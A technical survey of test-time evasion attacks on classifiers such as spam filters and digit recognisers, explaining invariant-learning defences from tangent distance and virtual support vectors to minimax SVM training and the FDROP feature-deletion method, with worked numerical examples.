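# Test-time attacks that exploit the invariances of a classification task, and invariant learning as a defence

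## Attacks that leave the true class unchanged, and how a classifier is trained

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. It might label an email as "spam" or "legitimate", or a picture of a handwritten digit as one of the ten digits. In a test-time evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong class. Many of these attacks use alterations that do not change the input's true class. A spam email with one misspelt word is still spam, and a 4 that leans a few degrees is still a 4. To defend against these attacks with invariant learning, the designer lists such changes in advance, then trains or builds the classifier so that its output does not depend on them.

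The defence usually takes more computation, because it trains the classifier against many versions of every input. It also assumes that changes that look harmless leave the class unchanged, but some of them alter it.

### Training time and test time

At training time, an algorithm receives examples with their correct classes, or labels, and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels reasonably well. At test time, the numbers stay fixed and the classifier labels new inputs. The usual justification for this procedure is stationarity, the assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) points out that an attacker with some control over either kind of input can easily break this assumption.

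Their taxonomy, which most later work follows, sorts attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack tampers with the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits mistakes that the finished classifier already makes. The second is the kind of damage. An integrity attack gets a harmful input accepted, while an availability attack makes the system unusable, typically by making it reject legitimate inputs. The third is whether the attack targets one particular input or is indiscriminate.

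Test-time evasion is an exploratory attack, mostly on integrity. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a "shifty spammer" who swaps common spam words for rarer synonyms until the message reaches the inbox. The spammer needs some way to find out whether the message got through, and can change it only so much, because a heavily garbled advertisement sells less. Exploratory attacks on the availability of a learning component are uncommon. Barreno and colleagues suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training data has easier ways to do it.

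Poisoning, by contrast, is causative. Before a campaign, a spammer might send innocent messages that contain the words of the coming advertisement in a different order. If the filter is retrained on those messages, it learns to treat the words as harmless. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps the same division in its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage, and lists evasion among the integrity violations.

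The boundary between training and testing is less sharp than it was. Some recent models for tabular data receive labelled examples with each query and use them to classify it without retraining. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes context-time attacks, which alter those labelled examples, from test-time attacks, which alter the row to be classified. A context-time attack happens after the model's weights are final, but it works much like poisoning.

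### Changes that keep the class

Write c(x) for the true class of an input x. A task invariance is the fact that some change s leaves the true class the same:

c(s(x)) = c(x)

The transformation set, S, contains all the changes that the designer assumes to have this property and that the attacker may use. Leaving the input alone counts as one of them. If f(x) is the classifier's answer, an attack on x is a change s in S for which

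f(s(x)) ≠ c(x)

This definition does not require the change to be small. Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns* that the main misconception about evasion is that an attacker should perturb the input as little as possible. The application limits which changes an attacker can make. A malicious program must still do its damage, so its author can insert instructions that never run but cannot freely remove the ones that cause the damage. The much-studied attack that adds faint noise to a photograph is the special case in which S contains every pixel change below a certain size. Rotating the photograph can change a large share of its pixels by a lot, yet a person would still name the same object.

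Real attackers seem to know this. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers went through 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, i.e. inputs altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing optimal perturbations.

S is hard to write down correctly. Teo, Globerson and colleagues note in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007) that most invariances hold only near the original input. A 6 rotated slightly is still a 6, but rotating it too far makes it a 9. A spam filter should treat "V1agra" the same as "Viagra", yet one substitution and one insertion can turn "Viagra" into "diagram". Other invariances hold only for some classes. A mirrored 0 or 8 is still a 0 or an 8, but a mirrored 2 is no longer a proper 2.

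Turning a 6 by ten degrees is harmless, but eighteen such turns make a half-turn, which produces a 9. A set of small changes therefore cannot simply be extended to include all their combinations. Much of the theory nevertheless uses sets that include their own combinations. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, mostly assume that the changes form a group, which means that applying any two in sequence gives another change in the set, and that every change can be undone by another in the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, but they would be a bad choice of S for digits because they include the half-turn. Cropping does not form a group, since a second crop cannot restore what the first one removed. The orbit of x is the set of all inputs that the group can produce from x, and a classifier h is invariant on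 that orbit if it gives every input in it the same label, so that h(gx) = h(x) for every g in the group.

An invariance that holds for only one class is harder to use at test time than in training. Teo and colleagues let the permitted changes depend on the label. This is easy in training because every example has a label, so the designer can mirror the 0s and leave the 2s alone. A program that normalises pictures before classifying them cannot apply the same rule, because the label is not yet known. Whichever method the designer chooses, a mistake in S means training on examples whose assumed labels are wrong.

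### Margin, hinge loss and the support vector machine

The early methods of invariant learning, and much of the later theory, build on the linear classifier. It takes as input a list of numbers, called features. For an email, these might record which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in it. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x, usually with a constant b added. A positive score means one class (say, spam) and a negative score the other.

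Let the label y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The margin of an example is its score multiplied by y, so it is positive when the answer is correct and negative when it is wrong. Many texts use the word differently. For example, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) uses it for the distance from the dividing surface to the nearest training point. The two meanings are closely related, since dividing a point's signed score by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, gives its distance from the surface.

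Training needs a measure of how bad an answer is. The hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − margin)

The loss is 0 for a margin of 1 or more, 0.6 for a margin of 0.4, and 1.5 for a margin of −0.5. An example on the correct side of the boundary therefore still incurs a loss if its margin is less than 1.

A low loss on the training data is not sufficient, because a classifier can fit the peculiarities of its examples and then do badly on new ones. Regularisation is the usual remedy: an extra penalty on complicated classifiers, which for a linear one typically means large weights. The support vector machine (SVM) combines the two. It chooses the weights that minimise

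½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the training examples and the constant C sets how much a training error matters relative to the size of the weights. (The formula leaves out b.) Short weight vectors with margins of at least 1 put the examples far from the dividing surface, which is why the method has a reputation for generalising well. The problem is also convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. Only examples with a margin of 1 or less shape the solution, and these, loosely speaking, are the support vectors. A mathematical device called a kernel extends the method to curved dividing surfaces.

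Suppose, for example, that a spam filter has one feature for each of the words "cheap", "pills" and "order", equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, and that the only training example is a spam message containing all three. With C = 1 and b = 0, the weights (1, 0, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) both give the message a score of 1 and no hinge loss. The regularisation term is 0.5 for the first set of weights and about 0.17 for the second, so the SVM spreads the weight over the three words.

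### Training against the worst change

Suppose the spammer can now misspell any one word. "Pi11s" is not in the vocabulary, so its feature drops from 1 to 0. With the weights (1, 0, 0), misspelling "cheap" lowers the score to 0, the same as for a blank message. With equal weights of ⅓, the score falls to ⅔, which is still positive but gives a hinge loss of ⅓. Regularisation has helped, but only by accident, because it uses no information about what the attacker can do. Globerson and Roweis made the same criticism of regularisation as a generic defence in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), and trained against the deletion of features instead.

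The alternative is to put the attacker into the objective. The worst-case loss of an example is the largest loss that any change in S can cause on it, and the minimax objective is to choose the weights that make this largest loss, summed over the examples, as small as possible. For the SVM, the regularisation term stays as it was:

minimise over w: ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max over s in S of max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·s(xᵢ))

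In the three-word example, the solution is (½, ½, ½). The intact message has a score of 1.5, higher than ordinary training would produce, and any single misspelling lowers it to 1.

| Weights | ½‖w‖² | Hinge loss, message intact | Hinge loss, worst misspelling | Ordinary SVM total | Minimax total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
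| (½, ½, ½) | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In a chapter for *Dataset Shift* (2008), by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis describe the objective as a game in which one player picks the weights and the other picks the damage. They concede that real spammers may not know the details of the filter and are then weaker than the opponent in the formula. But they argue that a classifier built for the strongest opponent also withstands weaker ones, and that the designer does not have to guess at a statistical model of the attacker. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) assume an attacker who knows the trained model exactly. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that the strength of a security mechanism must not depend on keeping its workings secret.

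However, Barreno and colleagues expect that changes that harden an algorithm against the worst case will generally make it less effective on average. Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data, usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The protection also does not extend beyond S. If the spammer misspells two of the three words, the weights of ½ give a score of only 0.5, so the hinge loss is positive again.

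The maximum in the formula is inside the sum, so the attacker can look at each message and choose a change to suit it. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, study an attacker who must commit to one change before seeing any test input, which puts the maximum outside the average. Suppose a filter recognises one spam message only by "cheap" and another only by "pills". An attacker who can choose a different word to misspell in each message gets both through, while one who has to misspell the same word everywhere gets only one through. The second, weaker attacker is a suitable model for attacks that people prepare in advance, such as a printed patch that confuses image classifiers or a fixed string of text added to requests to a language model.

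Solving a minimax problem takes both labelled data and computation. Sample complexity, as Shao and colleagues define it, is the smallest number of labelled examples with which some training method achieves an error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Training complexity is the computing time and memory that training takes. Rotating 1,000 labelled pictures by quarter-turns yields 4,000 training pictures without any new labelling, so the computation grows while the amount of labelled data stays the same. Misspellings can produce far more variants. There are about 17 trillion ways to misspell 10 words in a message of 100 different words, which is too many for any computer to train on one by one.

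Montasser and colleagues show that when S is small enough to list and some available classifier makes no errors under any of the changes, the designer can train in either of two ways. One is to run an ordinary training routine once on all the transformed copies. The other is to run it several times on much smaller samples, with the number of runs growing only with the logarithm of the number of copies.

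## Before 2006: invariance as an aid to accuracy, and spammers who rewrote their messages

Engineers trained classifiers on transformed copies of their data long before anyone did so for security. In the 1990s, teams building systems to read handwritten digits used invariances to get more out of a limited number of labelled images. Nobody was trying to fool those systems. Spammers were trying to evade spam filters, and by 2004 researchers were measuring how easily they could do it, but there was little overlap between this research and the work on invariances.

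### Tangent distance

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. For pictures, the simplest measure of closeness is the Euclidean distance, which compares them pixel by pixel. Simard, Le Cun and Denker (1993), in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, give an example where this measure fails because a 9 lies closer to a stored 4 than to a stored 9 that differs from it mainly by a rotation and a thicker line.

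Treat each pixel as one coordinate, so that a picture is a point in a space of many dimensions. Rotating the picture gradually moves the point along a curve, and several kinds of change together produce a curved surface. Ideally, the classifier would measure the shortest distance between the surfaces of two pictures. That is a hard problem with many false minima, so Simard and colleagues replaced each surface with the flat plane that touches it at the original picture. The plane's directions are the tangent vectors, which record how the pixels change under a very small rotation, shift and so on. For pictures E and P, with their tangent vectors in the matrices L_E and L_P, the tangent distance is

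D(E, P) = min over a and b of ‖(E + L_E a) − (P + L_P b)‖²

where a and b are the amounts of each change. This is a least-squares problem, which a computer solves quickly. The flat plane also deals with the 6 that becomes a 9. It stays close to the true surface only for small rotations, so a slightly turned 6 remains near the original while a 9 remains far away.

Simard and colleagues used seven changes: shifts in two directions, rotation, scaling, two distortions that shear or squeeze the digit, and a change of line thickness. They stored 9,709 digits from US mail envelopes and tested on 2,007 others. Their method had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 5.9% for the Euclidean distance and 3.3% for their best neural network. Two members of the group labelled the test digits by hand, with an error rate of 2.5%. Without the thickness change, the method's error rate rose to 3.3%, so choosing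 the right changes for handwriting mattered a good deal.

Tangent distance needs no training beyond storing the examples, but classifying a new picture takes a lot of computation. Comparing two 256-pixel pictures with seven tangent vectors each takes more than 16,000 multiplications, against 256 for the Euclidean distance. Simard and colleagues therefore used the Euclidean distance to pick the 100 nearest candidates and computed the tangent distance only for those. This was about a hundred times faster than computing it for all 10,000 or so stored digits, with no loss of accuracy. Simard later worked on speeding up the search further in *Efficient Computation of Complex Distance Metrics Using Hierarchical Filtering*.

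The team also entered the method in a competition run by the US standards institute. Census workers had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the test digits. The team came first among the 25 entrants who used the supplied training data. But the method's error was much higher on the students' digits than on census workers' digits that the team had set aside. Seven known changes did not account for all the differences between the two groups' handwriting.

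### Virtual examples and virtual support vectors

A simpler way to use an invariance is to transform the training examples and add the copies, called virtual examples, to the training set with the same labels. This works with any learning algorithm, but it makes the training set much larger. Applying 20 transformations to 1,000 labelled digits adds 20,000 copies, for a total of 21,000 training points. An SVM with a kernel uses a table of similarities between all pairs of training points, and this table would grow from 1 million entries to 441 million. Combining changes adds even more points, since five settings for each of Simard's seven changes give 5⁷ = 78,125 versions of each digit, or about 78 million for the whole set.

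Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, kept the training set much smaller by transforming only the support vectors, since these alone determine an SVM's boundary. The designer trains once on the original data, keeps the support vectors, adds transformed copies of them and trains again. If 100 of the 1,000 digits are support vectors, the second run has 2,100 training points instead of 21,000. In *Improving the accuracy and speed of support vector learning machines* (1997), these virtual support vectors reduced the error on 10,000 test digits from 1.4% to 1%. Chapelle and Schölkopf (2001), in *Incorporating Invariances in Non-Linear Support Vector Machines*, describe the technique as the previous method of choice and report better results on a digit task from building the invariance into the kernel.

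The shortcut skips digits that are not support vectors, which matters more against an attacker than for ordinary handwriting. The designer never transforms a digit with a margin of 1.3, for example, although turning it by ten degrees might push it across the boundary. If few people write their digits at that angle, the average error barely changes, but an attacker would look for such cases. Teo and colleagues also object that it is unclear what objective the two-step procedure optimises.

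### Training on infinitely many versions

Any finite set of copies leaves gaps between the chosen angles. Graepel and Herbrich (2003), in *Invariant Pattern Recognition by Semidefinite Programming Machines*, instead required the classifier to be right at every angle θ. With the usual margin of 1, the condition for a training example is

y w·x(θ) ≥ 1 for all θ

which amounts to infinitely many constraints. To make them manageable, they approximated the rotated picture by a polynomial, for example x(θ) ≈ x₀ + θx₁ + θ²x₂, where x₀ is the original picture and x₁ and x₂ come from its first and second derivatives with respect to the angle. The condition then says that a quadratic in θ never goes below zero:

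p₀ + p₁θ + p₂θ² ≥ 0, with p₀ = y w·x₀ − 1, p₁ = y w·x₁ and p₂ = y w·x₂

This holds for every θ exactly when p₀ and p₂ are not negative and 4p₀p₂ ≥ p₁². Equivalently, the 2 × 2 matrix with p₀ and p₂ on its diagonal and p₁/2 elsewhere has no negative eigenvalue. An optimisation problem with matrix conditions of this kind is a semidefinite programme. The solution also gives the angle at which each critical example comes closest to the boundary, even if the training data included no picture of the example at that angle.

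The method covers one smooth change at a time, such as rotation. Limiting the angle to a range, say 20 degrees either way, doubles the degree of the polynomial. With several changes at once, the matrix condition still guarantees that the polynomial is never negative, but it also rules out some acceptable classifiers. The matrices grow linearly with the number of changes, far more slowly than a grid of virtual examples would. Kernels are a bigger obstacle, because the exact calculation takes on the order of n⁴ steps for n pixels, or about 4 billion for a 256-pixel digit.

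Graepel and Herbrich tested the method on all 45 pairs of digits, with 50 training sets of only 20 pictures for each pair. It clearly beat the ordinary SVM and was slightly better than virtual support vectors. They expected modern solvers to handle 100,000 to a million examples. Four years later, Teo and colleagues were less hopeful. They wrote that computing time grows faster than the cube of the amount of data, so ten times as much data takes more than a thousand times as long.

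Bhattacharyya, Pannagadatta and Smola (2005), in *A Second order Cone Programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, started from a different problem. When a value is missing from a record, the usual remedy is to fill in an estimate and treat it as a measurement. They kept the uncertainty, and required the classifier to be right with probability κ when the true values follow a normal distribution around the estimate x̄ with covariance Σ. For κ above one half, this is the same as being right everywhere in an ellipsoid around x̄:

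y(w·x̄ + b) ≥ 1 − ξ + γ‖Σ^½ w‖

Here ξ is the training error allowed on the example, and the last term is the most that any point in the ellipsoid can take off the margin. The factor γ grows with κ, from 0 at κ = 0.5, which gives the ordinary SVM, to about 1.64 at κ = 0.95. Because the length ‖Σ^½ w‖ contains a square root, training becomes a second-order cone programme, which is harder to solve than the SVM's quadratic programme.

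They tried the method on three public data sets of 270 to 768 records, deleting half the values in some records. Judged by worst-case error, it was only marginally better than filling the gaps with estimates when half the records had gaps, but significantly better when 90% did. Teo and colleagues considered the approach limited to very small data sets. *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data* (Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola, 2006) extended the method to regression, the prediction of numbers.

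Bhattacharyya and colleagues also noticed that several methods shared one constraint, namely that the classifier must be right for all x in a set Sᵢ around each training example:

| Shape of the set Sᵢ | Type of optimisation problem |
|---|---|
| The example alone (ordinary SVM) | Quadratic programme |
| A region with flat sides | Quadratic programme |
| A list of variants and all mixtures of them | Quadratic programme |
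| A polynomial curve, as in Graepel and Herbrich | Semidefinite programme |
| An ellipsoid | Second-order cone programme |

The problem is easy when the variants are listed, because a linear classifier that is right on all of them is also right on their mixtures. The shared constraint is already equivalent to the minimax objective, since the smallest slack ξ that satisfies it equals the worst hinge loss over the set. But the sets represented rotation, noise and missing measurements, rather than the choices of an opponent looking for the worst point.

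### Good words in spam

Many spam filters of the time used naive Bayes, a linear classifier in which the weight of a word is the logarithm of how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter treats words as independent, so it adds their weights to get a message's score, and blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights, so a spammer can lower the score by adding them below the advertisement.

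Paul Graham, an early advocate of these filters, argued in 2002 that the trick would fail because the most innocent words are the names of a person's friends and the terms of their work, which a spammer cannot know. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recounts two attacks he had presented in 2004 against the filter POPFile. Both are evasion attacks, not poisoning, despite the article's title. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he used a web bug, a remote image that shows when someone opens the message, and trained a second filter on which random words had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. Turning off remote images stops this attack.

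Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added common English words to spam instead. They trained two filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They took one very short spam that both filters recognised and made 1,000 variants of it for each number of added words. CRM114 never passed a variant as legitimate. SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 variants with 100 common words and marked the other 57 as unsure. With 100 random dictionary words, it passed none and marked 978 as unsure. After the original spam was added to its training data, SpamBayes still passed 735 variants with 100 common words. However, all the variants came from one message, and Graham-Cumming reports criticism that the test emails had very little header information, which most such filters rely on heavily.

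The largest of these studies, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but fits them to predict the labels directly. All users shared the same filters, so there was little of the protection that Graham expected from personal vocabularies. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Words that were frequent in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better, and a spammer could find them in public collections without sending any test messages.

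A spammer who can test messages does better still. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one legitimate message and one spam, and changes the legitimate message word by word until the filter blocks it, which leaves it just over the threshold. The spammer then adds dictionary words to this message one at a time, and any word that gets it through is a good word. A longer version of the search ranks the good words by strength. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

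| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best public word list, no testing | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing, any good words | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing, strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes without an attack, but it was easier to defeat by testing because it put large weights on a few words. Stronger regularisation made the attacker use 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining on the spammers' latest messages. In their trial, retrained filters blocked about as much spam under attack as the original filters had blocked without one. But retraining always comes after the attack, and Lowd and Meek could only assume and hope that filters can be retrained faster than spammers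 find new words.

### A filter that expects the spammer's next move

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to design a spam filter that countered the attack in advance. They treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. In their main example, the spammer gains 20 units when a spam message gets through and loses 1 unit for each added word.

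The designer begins by training naive Bayes on untouched mail. The spammer, who knows all its weights, finds the cheapest changes that bring a spam below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than the gain. The designer then reasons backwards. Let A(x) be the message that this spammer would send in place of the original spam x. The probability that a spam arrives in the form x′ is

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over all x with A(x) = x′

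The new filter uses this probability instead of the original one. A message that only just passes the old filter because it contains a few very innocent words therefore becomes suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the new filter on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams. Naive Bayes missed 94 of the untouched spams and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while naive Bayes blocked two. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, naive Bayes missed 408 and the new filter missed 164.

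These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer believes the filter is still plain naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek call these assumptions unrealistic, and in a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), they study attackers who must learn about the classifier by querying it. A lemma in Dalvi's paper also implies a simple way around the filter. Suppose the spammer adds a few more innocent words than necessary, so that the message would pass the old filter even with any one of them removed. The message is then not the minimum-cost disguise for any spam, so the sum has no altered spams to include, and the filter falls back on the naive Bayes answer and lets the message through.

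The game did not reach an equilibrium when it was played repeatedly. Once spammers overused a set of innocent words, the filter began to count those words against a message, so the spammers dropped them, and a round later the words looked innocent again. As a result, the filter's performance swung between two levels. Researchers returned to the question of what the attacker wants and knows in game models from 2009 onwards.

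A constraint that holds for every x in a set would have covered the spammer who adds too many words, because it does not depend on which change the spammer prefers. In 2005, though, the only sets anyone could handle were curves, ellipsoids and short lists, while a spammer can add, remove or misspell whole words in trillions of combinations. Nobody had yet used these edits as the transformation set and found a way to train against the worst of them without listing them all.

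## 2006: training against the deletion of the most useful features

Globerson and Roweis solved this problem for one kind of edit, the removal of features. In their method, FDROP, an opponent can zero out up to K features of each training example, and the designer looks for the weights that perform best against the most harmful deletion. The method addresses features that are informative during training but missing at test time. For example, a word like "hurricane" can be a strong sign of spam for a few weeks and then disappear, and individual pixels in a camera can fail.

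Training against the worst case spares the designer from guessing which features will go missing, but it requires a limit on K, since an opponent who could delete everything would leave the classifier with no information. Ginodi's 2010 thesis *Gaussian Robust Classification*, which Globerson supervised, links this kind of opponent to the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two lists differ. FDROP limits how many values can disappear, however large they are, whereas the ellipsoids of Bhattacharyya and colleagues limited how far the values could move.

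### Finding the worst deletion

For a training example xᵢ with label yᵢ, let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the opponent deletes feature j and 0 if not. The worst-case hinge loss is

max over aᵢ of max(0, 1 − yᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢⱼ (1 − aᵢⱼ)), with every aᵢⱼ equal to 0 or 1 and Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = K

Without deletions, the margin is a sum of contributions yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, one for each feature. Deleting a feature removes its contribution and leaves the others as they were, so the opponent does the most damage by deleting the K features with the largest contributions. Finding the worst of the 17 trillion ways to misspell ten words out of 100 therefore only requires sorting 100 numbers. If tᵢ is the sum of the K largest contributions, the worst-case loss is

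max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + tᵢ)

The formula requires the opponent to delete exactly K features, although Globerson and Roweis describe K as a maximum. The difference rarely matters for emails or pictures of digits, because most of their features are already zero and the opponent can use up any spare deletions by deleting zeros, which has no effect.

Suppose there is a single training example with four features, x = (3, 1, 1, 1), and the label y = +1. There is no constant b, and the margin must be at least 1 (a "hard" margin). The ordinary SVM chooses the shortest weight vector that meets this constraint, which is (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12). The first feature contributes 3/4 to the margin and the others contribute 1/12 each. If the opponent deletes the first feature, the margin falls from 1 to 1/4.

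### From a game to one quadratic programme

Training is harder than finding the worst deletion for fixed weights, because changing the weights can change which deletion is worst. Globerson and Roweis got around this by rewriting the opponent's choice in two steps.

They first allow partial deletions, so that aᵢⱼ can be any number from 0 to 1, with the total still equal to K. This turns the choice into a linear programme, i.e. the optimisation of a linear function over a region with flat sides. Such a function always reaches its maximum at a corner of the region, and here the corners contain only zeros and ones. To see why, suppose that a point has a fractional coordinate. Since the coordinates add up to the whole number K, at least one other coordinate must be fractional too. It is then possible to move a small amount from the first to the second, or from the second to the first, without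 leaving the region. The point therefore lies midway between two other permitted points and cannot be a corner. Partial deletion gives the opponent no advantage, so the relaxed problem has the same answer as the original. (A question in the University of Cambridge's *Topics in Convex Optimisation* (2019) exam takes students through this proof and the next step.)

The opponent's maximisation is still inside the designer's minimisation, and it multiplies the unknown deletions by the unknown weights. The second step removes it with linear programming duality, which pairs a maximisation problem with a minimisation problem that has the same optimal value. For the opponent's choice, the partner is

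tᵢ = min of K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, subject to vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ for every j

Here zᵢ is a threshold. At the optimum it can equal the K-th largest contribution, and each vᵢⱼ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. With the SVM weights above and K = 2, the threshold is 1/12 and the first feature exceeds it by 2/3. The formula gives 2/12 + 2/3 = 5/6, which is the sum of the two largest contributions, 3/4 and 1/12. This technique was already familiar in optimisation. Skaf (2005) used it in a worked solution to a textbook exercise to limit how much of an investment portfolio could be in its largest holdings.

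Designer and opponent now both have minimisation problems, which can be merged into one:

minimise over w, t, z and v: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + tᵢ)

subject to tᵢ ≥ K zᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ

Training FDROP, like training an ordinary SVM, is a convex quadratic programme that standard software can solve exactly. In their chapter in the book edited by Quiñonero Candela and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis contrast it with the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, which allows more kinds of edit, but whose best strategy is so hard to compute that it has to be approximated. They also point out that FDROP amounts to training on virtual examples, one for each possible deletion, without generating them.

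For the example with four features and K = 1, FDROP produces the weights (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each feature now contributes 1/3, so any single deletion leaves a margin of 1.

| | Ordinary SVM | FDROP, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12) | (1/9, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Squared length of the weight vector | 0.083 | 0.346 |
| Margin with all features | 1 | 4/3 |
| Margin without feature 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
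| Margin without one of the others | 11/12 | 1 |

A larger weight on feature 1 would be pointless, because the opponent would delete that feature. The protection makes the weight vector longer, so the intact example is 2.3 units from the dividing surface, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary SVM. After the opponent deletes feature 1, the distances are 1.7 for FDROP and 0.9 for the SVM.

The ordinary SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples. FDROP's is a weighted sum of partly deleted examples:

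w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ ∘ (1 − λᵢ)

Here ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, αᵢ is the importance of example i, and the entries of λᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to K. In the four-feature example, α is 28/81 and λ is (25/28, 1/28, 1/28, 1/28), so the solution deletes about 89% of feature 1 and 4% of each of the others. All four features then contribute equally, so the opponent has no single best deletion. The solution is a mixture of the four virtual examples, with the largest weight on the one without feature 1.

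### Shared deletions, kernels and cost

FDROP lets the opponent delete different features from different examples. Globerson and Roweis also considered an opponent who must delete the same K features from every example, as when a sensor breaks permanently. Training against this opponent is harder, although it is weaker.

When the opponent can choose a separate deletion for each example, it only has to find the one that gives that example the lowest score. When it must delete the same features from every example, it has to balance their effects, because a feature that is vital for one example may be useless for another. The opponent must then maximise a sum of hinge losses, and the bend in the hinge makes this a non-convex problem for which Globerson and Roweis saw no efficient method. The designer's problem remains convex, so the method works if a computer can list every set of K features.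 But in their experiments, K often had to be around 10 or more. There are about 43 billion ways to choose 10 features out of 57, and far more ways to choose 10 pixels from a picture with hundreds.

FDROP is limited to linear classifiers because it is hard to combine with kernels, whereas the older method of adding virtual examples works with any kernel. An SVM's table of similarities between training examples stays fixed during training, but FDROP requires similarities between examples with some features deleted, which change whenever the deletions change. For most curved boundaries, the problem would also stop being convex, so it would have to be worked out separately for each kernel, with no guarantee of finding the best solution.

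Even for linear classifiers, the quadratic programme has on the order of nd variables for n training examples and d features, compared with n + d for the SVM. For 1,000 examples with 1,000 features, that is about a million variables instead of 2,000. Each constraint involves only a small share of the variables, and Globerson and Roweis considered the problem feasible when n and d were each around 1,000. The chapter in Quiñonero Candela and colleagues gives a less optimistic assessment of standard solvers. Each step of a typical one needs memory that grows with the square of nd and time that grows with its cube, so doubling the number of examples would make a step take eight times as long. A faster solver from 2007 reduced the growth in both memory and time to linear.

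### Experiments with missing pixels and words

The first experiment used artificial data with 20 features. The labelling rule gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. Globerson and Roweis trained an SVM and FDROP with K = 1 on intact examples, then deleted the first feature from the test examples with a probability raised from 0 to 1. The SVM's error grew with this probability, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. FDROP's opponent had picked the first feature for deletion in every positive example that contained it. The test matched FDROP's training unusually well, since it removed only the feature that a worst-case opponent would target.

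For a more realistic test, they used MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel pictures of handwritten digits. They chose 12 pairs of digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9, and trained on only 50 pictures of each digit. They deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each of 300 test pictures, and repeated this with 20 random subsets of the data. As they deleted more pixels, FDROP's error rose more slowly than the SVM's.

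They also trained spam filters on 50 emails, using two collections. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam. The other collection contained 5,000 emails from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, 40% of them spam. On this second collection, FDROP lost its advantage after about 20 deletions, and beyond that both filters did no better than one that labels every message legitimate.

The later chapter adds a much larger test with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. The training emails came from one inbox and the 7,500 test emails from three others. The quadratic programme would have had more than 800 million variables, so this test used the faster solver. FDROP performed best with K = 14.

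| Data | Training examples | Features | Features deleted in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
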